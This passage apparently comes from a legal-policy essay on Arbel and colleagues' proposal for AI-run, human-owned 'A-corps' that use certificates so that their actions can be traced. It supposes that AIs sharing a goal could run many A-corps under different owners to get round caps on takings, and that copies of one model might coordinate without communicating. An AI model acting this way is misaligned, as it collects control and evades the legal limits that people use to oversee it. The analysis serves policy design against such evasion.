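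Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company that AIs would run and people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its actions would be legally valid only if they had a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, so investigators could trace a taking to the company's human owners.

They also want the law to be able to deter the AIs themselves, which requires knowing which AIs share a goal. They expect A-corps to group these AIs together without an official deciding which ones belong. The AIs in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power, so they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that gave control to AIs with conflicting goals would waste their resources and fail. Each surviving A-corp would act like a single agent with stable aims and avoid conduct that cost it more in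 damages than it gained.

Certificates would help officials enforce a cap against someone who owned 60 A-corps, because officials could add together the takings of all 60. Certificates would help less if AIs with the same goal ran 60 A-corps that belonged to 60 different people. Each A-corp could take ten homes, and the AIs would then control 600. To prevent this, officials would have to show that the A-corps were acting together, much as competition authorities do with companies that fix prices. That could be difficult, because copies of the same model might choose the same plan without communicating.
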